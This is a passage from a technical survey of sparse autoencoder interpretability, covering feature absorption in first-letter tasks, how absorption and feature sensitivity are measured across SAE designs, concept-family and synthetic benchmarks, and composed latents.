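Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a different letter by editing the main latents. For each token, they picked a new letter at random, set the latent for the true letter to zero, and set the latent for the new letter to its average activation on tokens that start with that letter. They did this with SAEs from layers 0 to 9 and recorded how much the probability of the true letter fell and how much the probability of the new letter rose.

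With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit achieved substantial replacement on average. This is evidence that the main latents affect the model's answer and aren't merely correlated with the letter. But the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others, and its success also depended on which letters were involved.

Absorption would leave some tokens unaffected by this edit. For example, setting latent 6510 to zero on "short" in the layer 3 SAE would change nothing, because it is already at zero there, and latent 1085 would still add the S direction. Editing also worked better with the 16k SAEs than with the 65k ones, as expected from absorption if wider dictionaries have more latents for individual words.

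However, neither result identifies the cause. Some of the letter information could be in the reconstruction error or spread over several weakly active latents, and the average activation of the new letter's latent may be too weak to change the answer on some tokens. A more direct test would compare the edit's effect on tokens where the main latent fires and tokens where it doesn't.

The edits worked best at an L0 between 75 and 150. Chanin and colleagues link these SAEs' success to their higher F1 scores, but average F1 in the early layers was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Recall may matter more than F1, since switching off a latent has no effect on a token where it is already inactive. SAEs with a higher L0 have higher recall, which would explain why the edits worked better on them.

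### How far the result extends beyond "short"

One fully traced case is enough to show that absorption happens outside artificial data, but it doesn't show how many of latent 6510's errors are due to absorption. The F1 of 0.81 reflects false alarms as well as misses, and some misses may not involve an absorbing latent. Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption across their SAEs and found it in every one they tested. In an early version of the study, they listed their reliance on a single model as a limitation. For the NeurIPS 2025 version, they also trained SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

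The prompts are also unusual text. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, and the model has already processed two spelling exercises when it reaches "dog". A latent may therefore miss different words in spelling prompts than in ordinary prose, as Dorrell's results on unfamiliar text suggest. Similarly, the ablation shows that the model uses the S direction when it is prompted for a word's first letter, but the direction may matter much less when the model is continuing a story.

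These limits affect more than one study, because the first-letter task has become a standard test. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for comparing SAEs, uses it to measure absorption. *SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a calculation based on the probe direction, since ablation works only in early and middle layers. If first letters are an unusual kind of concept, an SAE's score on this task may be a poor guide to its other partial matches.

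In some respects, first letters are unusually favourable to absorption. The token alone determines the label, and "short" always starts with S. By contrast, whether a passage is deceptive depends on many words and their context. A narrower concept such as "makes a false promise" might usually but not always imply deception, and in the toy experiments even a 5% exception rate made absorption much milder. But the mechanism isn't specific to spelling, so any parent concept that reliably accompanies narrower ones should be at risk.

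Other concepts may also differ from first letters in geometry. Most letters have one or two latents that clearly align with the probe, so they can reasonably be described as having a main latent with gaps. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a less clear case in another language model, Mistral-7B, where the activations for the months of the year form a ring. They selected 77 SAE latents for their responses to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on those words.

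Dalili and Mahdavi argue that SAEs fragment such concepts because each latent has only one direction and a ring needs at least two dimensions. They prove that if a concept varies continuously over at least part of a ring in a plane, and only one latent may be active for it at a time, the minimum number of latents grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error allowed. Each latent then covers only a small part of the ring, so a check for one main latent could give "month" a low recall even though the dictionary represents every month.

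## How can absorption be told apart from an ordinary miss, and how often does it occur?

Chanin and colleagues compared cosine similarities and ran two ablations on a single word to show that the "short" latent had absorbed a first letter. To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, they needed an automated test they could run on every miss. The measured rates range from about 1% of words in a dense dictionary to perhaps a third in the worst wide and sparse ones. Both figures depend heavily on what the test accepts as absorption.

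### Five reasons for a silent main latent

Suppose that the main latent for "starts with S" is silent on a word that starts with S. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The language model doesn't represent the first letter of that word, so the latent had nothing to detect.
- The label is wrong. If the latent really responds to an S followed by a vowel, it is right to stay silent on "short". With vaguer concepts, the annotator may also have mislabelled the input.
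- A split latent covers the word, for example because one latent handles lower-case letters and another handles capitals.
- The SAE failed to reconstruct the information, which is now in the reconstruction error and belongs to no latent.
- A more specific latent has absorbed the concept.

For a coverage check, the largest difference is between absorption and information left in the reconstruction error. Absorbed information is still in the dictionary under another latent's label, whereas the dictionary has lost the information in the reconstruction error.

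### The original test

The test of Chanin and colleagues works through these explanations in order:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter, then find the main latents with k-sparse probes. The best single latent is always a main latent, and each further latent joins it if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Keep the words on which all main latents are silent but the probe identifies the letter correctly. If a letter has more than 200 such words, estimate the number of absorptions from a random 200.
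3. Estimate each latent's ablation effect on these words, meaning how far the model's preference for the correct letter drops without that latent.
4. Record an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter:

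$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorptions}}{\text{true positives of the probe}}$$

Step 3 uses integrated gradients, which approximates the effect of removing each latent by summing gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual activation.

The probe in step 2 excludes words whose first letter the model doesn't represent, and the k-sparse probes account for features split across several latents. If the information is in the reconstruction error, removing any one latent should make little difference, so no latent has the lead that step 4 requires. The test has no separate step for wrong labels. Words are very unlikely to be mislabelled because the labels come from spelling, but the best latent for a letter may still be a poor match, in which case its failure to fire is weak evidence of absorption. Requiring a minimum F1 would help. *Tree SAE* uses a cut-off of 0.4.

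The absorption rate is a share of words, not of misses. If a letter's main latents miss 20% of the words that the probe classifies correctly and the absorption rate is 5%, absorption accounts for a quarter of the misses, and the test doesn't explain the rest.

### What each threshold guards against

The F1 threshold of 0.03 stops split latents from counting as absorbers. Without it, the lower-case latent for L might be the only main latent, and it does not fire on "London". The upper-case latent does fire on it, aligns with the probe and would probably have the largest ablation effect, so the test would wrongly count this as absorption. The second latent for L raises F1 by about 0.08, and each later one adds less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates splits well.

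This threshold also limits how many words a single latent can absorb before it counts as a split. If a main latent has no false positives and catches 70% of a letter's words, a second latent that catches another 4.5% raises F1 from about 0.82 to 0.85, which is enough to make it a main latent too. If a latent for a common prefix absorbed that many words, the test would count it as part of a split and record no absorption.

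The cosine threshold of 0.025 is mainly used to discard latents unrelated to the probe direction, which saves running the ablation on them. According to Chanin and colleagues, nearly any value between 0 and 0.05 would work equally well. But the threshold is a weak filter, because about one random direction in nine in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Most of the evidence for absorption therefore has to come from the ablation.

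Requiring a lead of 1.0 ensures that the effect is strong and that one latent is responsible for it. The "short" latent passes easily. Chanin and colleagues expect any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well. They also tried measuring the model's preference against the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. In layers 0 to 3, the two methods gave nearly the same curve, though the average, which they kept, gave slightly lower rates.

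They chose all three thresholds by inspecting cases by hand. The ranges above are their judgement of what would work, and the paper doesn't give absorption rates at other settings. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper also doesn't estimate how often the test gives a false positive.

### Why the test stops at layer 17

The ablation removes a latent at the position of the word being spelled, but the model answers at the end of the prompt, so attention has to copy the letter from one position to the other. Chanin and colleagues swapped activations at individual layers and positions in a sample prompt and found that this happens at around layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. After that, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, because the letter has already been copied.

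The test would therefore detect no absorption in the later layers even if it were common, so the published rates cover only layers 0 to 17. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues after layer 17, which is plausible because an SAE's training loss doesn't depend on whether the model will use the information again.

### Is the rate too low or too high?

Chanin and colleagues say their rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses two patterns. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption. It also requires one dominant latent, which excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. These omissions could be large, since *SAEBench* reports from manual inspection that most absorption in some SAEs involved one or both patterns.

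The automated test could also count absorption where there is none. Removing a latent might hurt the answer only because of other information it carries about the word. For "short", the second ablation ruled this out by leaving the probe direction intact, but the automated test lacks that control and relies on the cosine threshold, which many unrelated latents pass by chance.

The rate is an underestimate only if these false alarms are rarer than the cases the test ignores. That seems likely given the observations in *SAEBench*, but it is still a guess without an estimate of how common the false alarms are. Repeating the second ablation on a sample of recorded absorptions could check this directly.

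### Replacing the ablation with a projection

Ablation is slow, it stops working in later layers, and it needs a prompt that reliably makes the model answer with a single token. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe an alternative that measures how much of the probe direction each latent supplies. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activation vector, $\mathbf{p}$ the probe direction, and $z_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the activation and decoder direction of latent $i$. A latent counts as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold $\tau_c$:

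$$\frac{z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}} > \tau_c$$

They suggest two further changes. Adding up the shares of several latents would catch shared absorption, and allowing the main latents a small share of their own would catch partial absorption. They didn't adopt these changes because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption occurs. They think including partial absorption gives a better idea of the overall level, but the strict version is better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

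*SAEBench* includes all three changes. It finds the main latents in the same way, with k up to 10, and then looks for words that meet three conditions. The probe must classify the word correctly. The main latents must supply less of the probe direction than the activation contains:

$$\sum_{i\in S_{\text{main}}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} \;<\; \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

Finally, other latents must supply at least a share $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ of it:

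$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S_{\text{abs}}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}} \;\geq\; \tau_{\text{pa}}$$

The set $S_{\text{abs}}$ contains up to $A_{\max}$ latents, chosen for their large positive contributions. Each must have a cosine of at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$ with the probe. A word that meets the conditions gets the score

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S_{\text{abs}}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i\in S_{\text{abs}}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}+\sum_{i\in S_{\text{main}}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

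and every other word gets 0. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. The benchmark's charts show 1 minus this score, so that higher is better.

This score is the fraction of the SAE's representation of the letter that comes from latents other than the main ones, whereas the original test gives each word a yes or a no.

The results depend on three settings, which vary between papers. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a different SAE design, describes the *SAEBench* test with much stricter values than *SAEBench* lists. Dalili and Mahdavi follow the benchmark's scoring rule with a limit of three absorbing latents and leave out letters on which the probe's F1 is 0.6 or lower.

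| | Minimum cosine $\tau_{\text{ps}}$ | Minimum share $\tau_{\text{pa}}$ | Most absorbing latents $A_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | −1 | 0 | the whole dictionary |
| *AbsTopK* | 0.025 | 0.4 | not given |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | 0.1 | not given | 3 |

The thresholds that *SAEBench* lists effectively disable the filters. Any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, because every cosine is at least −1 and every share of a positive contribution is at least 0.

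### One word through both tests

In an invented example, the model's activation on the word "snake" has a component of 10 along the "starts with S" probe, but the main latent does not fire. A latent for "snake" fires at 50 with a cosine of 0.12, so it supplies 6 of the 10. A latent for words that begin with "sn" fires at 10 with a cosine of 0.10 and supplies 1. The remaining 3 is in the reconstruction error.

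Suppose that in the original test, removing the "snake" latent lowers the model's preference for S by 4.0 and removing the "sn" latent lowers it by 0.6. The "snake" latent leads by 3.4 and its cosine is well above 0.025, so the test records an absorption. In the *SAEBench* test, the main latent supplies 0, which is less than 10, and the other latents supply 7. The score is $7/(7+0) = 1$, so the two tests agree.

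The table shows this case and three variations on it. The last column uses the settings that *AbsTopK* describes.

| Case | From the main latent | From other latents | Original test | *SAEBench* settings | Stricter settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant absorbing latent | 0 | 6 + 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The main latent also fires weakly | 1.2 | 6 + 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two latents share the work equally | 0 | 3.5 + 3.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
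| Ordinary miss, letter in the reconstruction error | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The original test excludes the second and third cases by design. It rejects any case where the main latent fires weakly, and when two latents have similar ablation effects, neither can lead the other by 1.0.

In the more worrying case, an ordinary miss, 9.7 of the 10 is in the reconstruction error, and an unrelated latent supplies 0.3 because its direction overlaps with the probe. With the settings that *SAEBench* lists, the score is $0.3/(0.3+0) = 1$, the same as for complete absorption. Whenever the main latents are silent, the formula gives 1 as long as any other latent has a positive component along the probe, and nearly every word would have such a latent. With these settings, the score doesn't distinguish absorption from an ordinary miss, whereas a minimum share of 0.4 rejects the miss.

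Words that the main latent detects normally can also get a small score. For example, if the main latent supplies 9 of the 10 and unrelated latents supply 0.5, the score is about 0.05 with the listed settings and 0 with the stricter ones.

### Measured rates

Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. They saw no obvious pattern by layer between layers 0 and 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Rates varied widely between letters, and the letters with the highest rates differed between SAEs, so an average over 26 letters is a poor estimate of the rate for any one letter.

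Their results are in plots, and the text gives no numbers. In their survey, Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rate at about 0.35, which they probably read from those plots. That figure is the extreme of the range rather than the rate for a typical SAE.

In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak repeated the first-letter measurement on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k latents at layer 12. The mean absorption rate was 0.032, but it varied with sparsity, from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. These figures don't confirm the 0.35, but they are consistent with it, because the original study also covers SAEs with 65k latents and finds more absorption in them.

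The absorption rate limits recall. If absorption causes the main latents to fail to fire on 12.7% of the words, their recall is at most 87.3%. At an absorption rate of 35%, the maximum is 65%, still far above the 25% that a latent with no false alarms needs to pass the cut-off in *Tree SAE*. By this strict measure, absorption alone would rarely stop an average letter from counting as covered, although it could for the worst letters.

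Absorption also occurred in all the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and also a TopK design for Llama. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a different design, JumpReLU, in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one design. Because computing power was limited, they trained only a few additional SAEs, which are better evidence that absorption occurs in other models than of how much it varies between them.

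The fractional score shows similar trends. In *SAEBench*, it rose for every design as dictionaries grew from 4k to 65k latents, though only slightly for one, and it was lower at higher L0. The formula could account for part of this, because sparser dictionaries have lower recall, and if every silent miss scores 1, lower recall raises the score even without absorption. The ablation-based rates are better evidence for these trends because they count a case only if it has a dominant latent.

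*SAEBench* also found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and suggests that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. If so, the probe is a less reliable reference in small models, and their scores may not carry over to larger ones.

### What happens when the probe uses the wrong cue

Every version of the test treats the probe direction as the model's direction for the concept. But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which can include a cue that is only correlated with the concept.

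The letter Q is a possible example, because almost every English word that starts with Q has U as its second letter. A probe for "starts with Q" could therefore put some weight on a direction for "second letter is U". A latent for "second letter is U" would then supply part of the probe direction on nearly every Q-word. With a lenient minimum share, the projection test would count this second-letter latent as absorbing even if the dictionary had a perfect Q latent, because the Q latent alone would not account for the whole probe direction. The score would then penalise the SAE for correctly separating two concepts.

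The ablation test offers more protection, because removing the second-letter latent should barely change the model's answer if the model doesn't use that letter to name the first one. The protection is incomplete because the model may use the same cue as the probe.

A probe can have a high F1 and still have this problem, since a cue that nearly always accompanies the concept also classifies it well. Dalili and Mahdavi leave out letters with poor probes, which removes noisy directions but not misleading ones. A better check is to test the probe on examples that contain only the concept or only the cue, such as "Qatar" for Q without U and "bus" for U without Q. Such examples are easy to find for spelling but much harder to find for a concept like deception, where a probe might respond to hostile language in general and a latent for hostility could look like an absorbing latent.

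### Checks that are still missing

Nobody in this literature seems to have tested the absorption score against known answers. Chanin (2026) audited other parts of *SAEBench* in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2% of their average, while one benchmark's scores varied by 16% to 39% at some settings. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure overall quality, so the audit gives no margin of error for differences in absorption between similar SAEs.

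The artificial data from the same audit would suit such a test. It contains 16,384 known concepts, of which 10,880 form trees where a child can occur only if its parent does. Researchers could train an SAE on this data, check directly whether a parent's latent fails to activate because a child's latent carries the parent's direction, and compare the result with the projection-based score. The ablation test would need a real language model.

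The tests also require a labelled concept, so they can't search a dictionary for absorption that nobody suspects. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a forum post, proposes a way to do this but reports that it doesn't work in practice. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, since absorption adds the parent's direction to the decoder only. The difference is large in their artificial data but may be too small to notice in a real SAE. If the absorbed letter were the only difference between the "short" latent's encoder and decoder, their cosine similarity would still be about 0.99. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 0.94 for the latents they examined in one layer of Pythia-160m, so ordinary mismatches could easily hide a difference that small.

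## Do hidden misses also affect concepts other than spelling?

Latents for many other concepts also fail to activate on text that seems to contain the concept. It is harder to tell how often absorption is the cause, because most of the evidence beyond spelling shows that latents miss cases but not why.

### Testing latents on newly written text

Tian and colleagues measure misses without a list of concepts. Their score, feature sensitivity, is the probability that a latent fires on text similar to its own activating examples. They estimate it in four steps:

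1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the latent fires. Ten contain its strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation strength. Each passage extends 10 tokens either side of the activating token.
2. Show these passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten new texts with the same properties.
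3. Run the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

The prompt contains no description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Leaving the description out also means that a wrong one can't cause a low score.

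The most detailed results come from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened passages. Most of these scored well, and 1,347 also had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could predict their activity well from a short description. But 82 of those 1,347 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so a latent can be easy to label and still miss most of the text that fits the label.

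These numbers are meaningful only if the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote resemble the examples. Tian and colleagues therefore had annotators compare 102 texts with a latent's activating passages, without telling them where each text came from. Of these, 62 were new texts on which the latent had not activated. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating passages, and called only one "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated. The results support the method, although the sample is small and at least one annotator was also an author of the paper. The latent might still depend on a cue that readers overlook.

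Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65k and 0.85 to 0.87 at about a million, so the average miss rate roughly doubled. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the latents fire.

They then tested seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, at widths from 4k to 65k and an L0 close to 80. Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in every design, including Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues developed to avoid problems in wide dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

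The averages cover only the latents that passed the filters, which removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65k and 79% at a million, the largest width. Rare latents and those that need a long context are the most likely to be missing, and their sensitivity could be better or worse than the averages.

### Larger gaps for broader topics

An earlier update on the Transformer Circuits Thread (July 2024), where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes much larger gaps. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson used Claude's relevance ratings to find text about neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They then checked whether the latents that Anthropic had previously presented as examples of these topics in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on this text. Firing on even one token of a 128-token snippet counted as detecting the topic.

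Despite this lenient rule, the latents didn't fire on most snippets about their topics, even highly relevant ones. For example, Claude rated one passage about proteins that inhibit nerve fibre growth 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience, but the brain-science latent didn't fire on any of its tokens.

The two studies used different models and dictionaries, and they also chose their test texts differently. Tian and colleagues tested each latent on texts that imitate passages on which it already fires, whereas Turner and colleagues started with the name of a topic and collected text about it. Suppose a latent seems to represent mathematics but never fires on algebra. None of its 15 activating passages would be about algebra, so GPT-4.1-mini might write ten new texts without any algebra either. The latent could then have a sensitivity close to 1 despite missing algebra entirely. A coverage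 check would be more likely to find this gap, because it starts with a listed topic, here mathematics, and tests the latent on labelled examples. Recall in such a check could therefore be much lower than the sensitivity averages suggest.

Turner and colleagues also looked for latents that fired where the highlighted ones didn't. Some of the neuroscience text activated a latent that fires mainly on tokens very close to the word "brain". For tourist attractions, a latent for descriptions of their history fired on every snippet that Claude had rated 9 or higher. But the latent that fired on the most neuroscience snippets seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies of people, and the equivalent latent for transit had no clear meaning. The team found no set of interpretable latents that accounted for all clear instances of a topic. They concluded that one latent's sensitivity is not representative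 of how well the whole SAE captures a concept.

Neither study identifies the cause of the misses. The latent that fires near "brain" might have absorbed part of a broader concept, or it might be one of several latents that the concept was split into. The "brain science" latent might also always have had a narrower meaning than its name suggests. Neither study used a probe, which could have helped distinguish these cases.

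The trends with width and L0 match those that Chanin and colleagues found for absorption, but they don't prove that absorption is the cause. Feature splitting also makes latents narrower as dictionaries grow, and a narrow cue is harder for GPT-4.1-mini to work out from 15 passages.

### Absorption in ten families of words

Dalili and Mahdavi come closer to testing the cause. They apply the projection-based absorption test to ten concept families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family is a parent concept, and its 4 to 16 members, such as "Monday", are the children. The examples come from ordinary text instead of spelling prompts, and a linear probe for each family provides the reference direction.

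They compare three ordinary SAE designs with their own alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). SASA replaces a latent's single decoder direction with a group of directions that span a small subspace. The sparsity limit applies to whole groups, so a group can activate for any month and represent the specific month with its internal coordinates.

All the dictionaries in the main comparison use activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and have 24,576 decoder directions, about 120 of which are active per token. SASA arranges them in 4,096 groups of six and activates 20 groups at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi report two scores. Mean absorption, as in *SAEBench*, measures how much of the concept is supplied by latents other than the main ones. Together, these absorbing latents must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction, which excludes small chance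 overlaps with the probe. Full absorption is the share of words on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of that component.

The table gives both scores in per cent, with standard deviations across three random seeds.

| | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 ± 3.0 | 22.8 ± 2.1 | 52.7 ± 18.0 | 25.0 ± 14.4 |
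| BatchTopK | 25.3 ± 2.3 | 21.4 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 29.6 ± 8.7 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 ± 3.5 | 35.0 ± 5.0 | 46.4 ± 3.6 | 25.2 ± 3.1 |
| SASA | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 23.9 ± 4.4 | 10.9 ± 4.0 |

For the ordinary SAEs, mean absorption is higher for concept families than for first letters, while full absorption is broadly similar. First letters are therefore not unusually prone to absorption by these measures. The main latents for families seem to fail to fire about as often as those for letters, but when they do fire, other latents seem to supply more of the concept.

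Full absorption can exceed mean absorption because the two scores use different cosine thresholds. A latent counts towards the mean score only if its cosine with the probe is at least 0.1, but the threshold for full absorption is only 0.025. The 0.1 threshold could exclude many real cases, because absorbing latents in Gemma-2-2B have low cosines with the probe.

Sparser dictionaries showed more absorption in Gemma-2-2B but less in GPT-2. In GPT-2, mean absorption for families ranged from 32% to 49% across the ordinary designs at an L0 of 60, and from 54% to 66% at an L0 of 240. Mean scores for first letters also rose with L0. A lower L0 therefore does not reliably indicate more absorption across models and scoring rules.

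The family scores also probably do not measure absorption in the original sense, where one broad latent has gaps. Suppose that a weekday latent fires on every weekday except Monday, and that all seven days are equally common. Adding a perfect Monday latent would raise F1 from 0.92 to 1.00. That gain is well above the threshold of 0.03, so the test would count the Monday latent as a second main latent and record no absorption. High scores probably come from messier arrangements, in which many latents each cover a few members, contexts or spellings, as may happen with the ring of months. The test also has no ablation to show whether the language model uses the direction that the other latents supply.

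Part of SASA's advantage on families comes from how the test counts absorption. The test treats each group of six directions as one unit, so it doesn't record a gap when one direction takes over from another in the same group. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary SAE, but raised the first-letter score only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The first-letter test counts each direction separately for every design, so SASA's lower score there can't come from treating a group as one unit. At an L0 of 60, however, BatchTopK had a lower mean first-letter score than SASA, 9.1% compared with 10.7%.

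SASA's lower absorption comes with slightly worse reconstructions. On a scale where 100% means that replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the language model's prediction loss unchanged, SASA scores 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs score between 99.6% and 99.7%. SASA's groups are also somewhat harder to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the ordinary SAEs.

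### Artificial data with known concepts

All these tests on language models depend on someone's judgement or on a probe to decide where a concept is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by generating the artificial data that Chanin later used in his audit, with its 16,384 known concepts. Each activation vector has 768 dimensions, and the generator produces it as follows:

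1. It draws which concepts occur. The most common has a rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some concepts tend to occur together.
2. It removes any child whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child of each parent, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. It gives each remaining concept a strength. A child tends to be stronger when its parent is.
4. It multiplies each concept's direction by its strength and adds the results together, along with a fixed offset.

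The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per concept. A vector contains 34 concepts on average. Because there are far more concepts than the 768 dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and the average cosine between a concept and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They paired each latent with the concept whose direction was closest to its decoder direction. They then calculated precision and recall without a probe, by comparing when the latent fired with the record of when that concept was present.

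The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of only about 0.88. The paper plots the SAEs' precision and recall without stating the values, but recall visibly rises and precision falls as L0 increases, as in the first-letter studies. A single latent with an F1 of 0.88 could have a recall as low as 0.79 if it had no false positives. Linear probes trained on the same vectors did much better, with an average precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAEs did worse even though every concept had a linear direction and every label was correct.

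Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the SAEs' difficulties to a combination of hierarchy, correlation and overlapping directions. The general ranking of designs stayed the same when they varied the depth of the hierarchy, but they report no run without a hierarchy, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall it causes. Their other experiments point to additional causes. F1 fell for every design when concepts varied more in strength, because a weak occurrence is hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping directions. Stronger correlations between concepts also lowered F1 slightly. The dictionaries also have only a quarter as many latents as there are concepts, which encourages feature hedging.

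A rough count suggests that absorption is unlikely to explain the whole difference in F1 between the best SAE and the probes. Chanin assumes that SAEs of this width learn roughly the 4,096 most common concepts, which include all 2,688 in the top three levels of the trees but only 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom. Absorption can affect a concept only if one of its children has its own latent, which would be true of just 992 of the 4,096. To explain the whole difference, absorption would have to lower the average F1 of those 992 by almost 0.4, which would be a severe drop.

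### Deception, bias and harmful intent

None of these results come from a direct test of a safety-relevant concept. The word families are everyday terms, and the artificial concepts have no meaning. Tian and colleagues use "harmful requests" as a hypothetical example of why sensitivity matters. Studying a latent that fires on all harmful requests can reveal how the model handles such requests in general, but if the latent fires on only some of them, the conclusions apply only to those. Their averages also don't describe latents chosen for their relevance to safety.

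The worry that absorption leaves gaps in latents for deception, bias or harmful intent is therefore an extrapolation. It is plausible if the dictionary has separate latents for particular kinds of harmful request. A latent for "asks for working malware" could absorb the "harmful request" direction more easily than a latent for malware in general, because the general latent would also fire on advice about removing malware.

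A direct test would need harmful requests labelled by type, and harmless requests on the same topics to check that the probe responds to harm and not to the topic. It would also need to measure recall separately for each type, because a latent that missed every malware request could still have an overall recall of 98% if those made up 2% of the harmful requests.

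## Why do some latents stand for combinations, and do they show that the parts are there?

Composed latents lower the sparsity penalty, as absorbing latents do, but they take up more of the dictionary. Absorption reuses the latents that a parent and child concept would have anyway, whereas a latent for "blue square" has to be added to the latents for "blue" and "square" or replace them. A composed latent also leaves unclear whether the language model represents "blue" and "square" separately, with the SAE merging them so that fewer latents are active, or treats the combination as a unit of its own.

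### What a composed latent saves

In Leask and colleagues' example with three colours and three shapes, composed coding needs nine latents instead of six, but only one fires per input instead of two. Suppose the model represents a blue square as $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ have length 1 and are at right angles. A composed latent then lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ without changing the reconstruction. Full absorption gives the same reduction when decoders have length 1.

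Representing $m$ colours and $n$ shapes separately takes $m+n$ latents, while representing every combination takes $mn$. With a hundred of each, that is 200 latents or 10,000. The dictionary's width therefore limits composition, because each latent used for a pair is unavailable for another concept. A dictionary too narrow for all the pairs would probably compose only the common ones.

Composition is also less advantageous when the strengths of the parts vary. Like an absorbing latent, a composed latent writes its two parts in a fixed ratio. If "blue" has strength $a$ and "square" has strength $b$, the composed latent alone leaves a squared error of at least $(a-b)^2/2$. A second latent can correct the error, but then two latents fire, as they would without composition.

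### What composition does to a match

If blue things come in $n$ equally common shapes, a "blue square" latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/n$ for "blue". Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

The F1 for "blue" is 0.5 with three shapes, 0.4 with four and 0.18 with ten, so "blue" would pass the rule in *Tree SAE* (an F1 above 0.4) with three shapes but not with four. The F1 also depends on the mix of test examples. If half of all blue things are squares, it is 0.67 however many other shapes there are.

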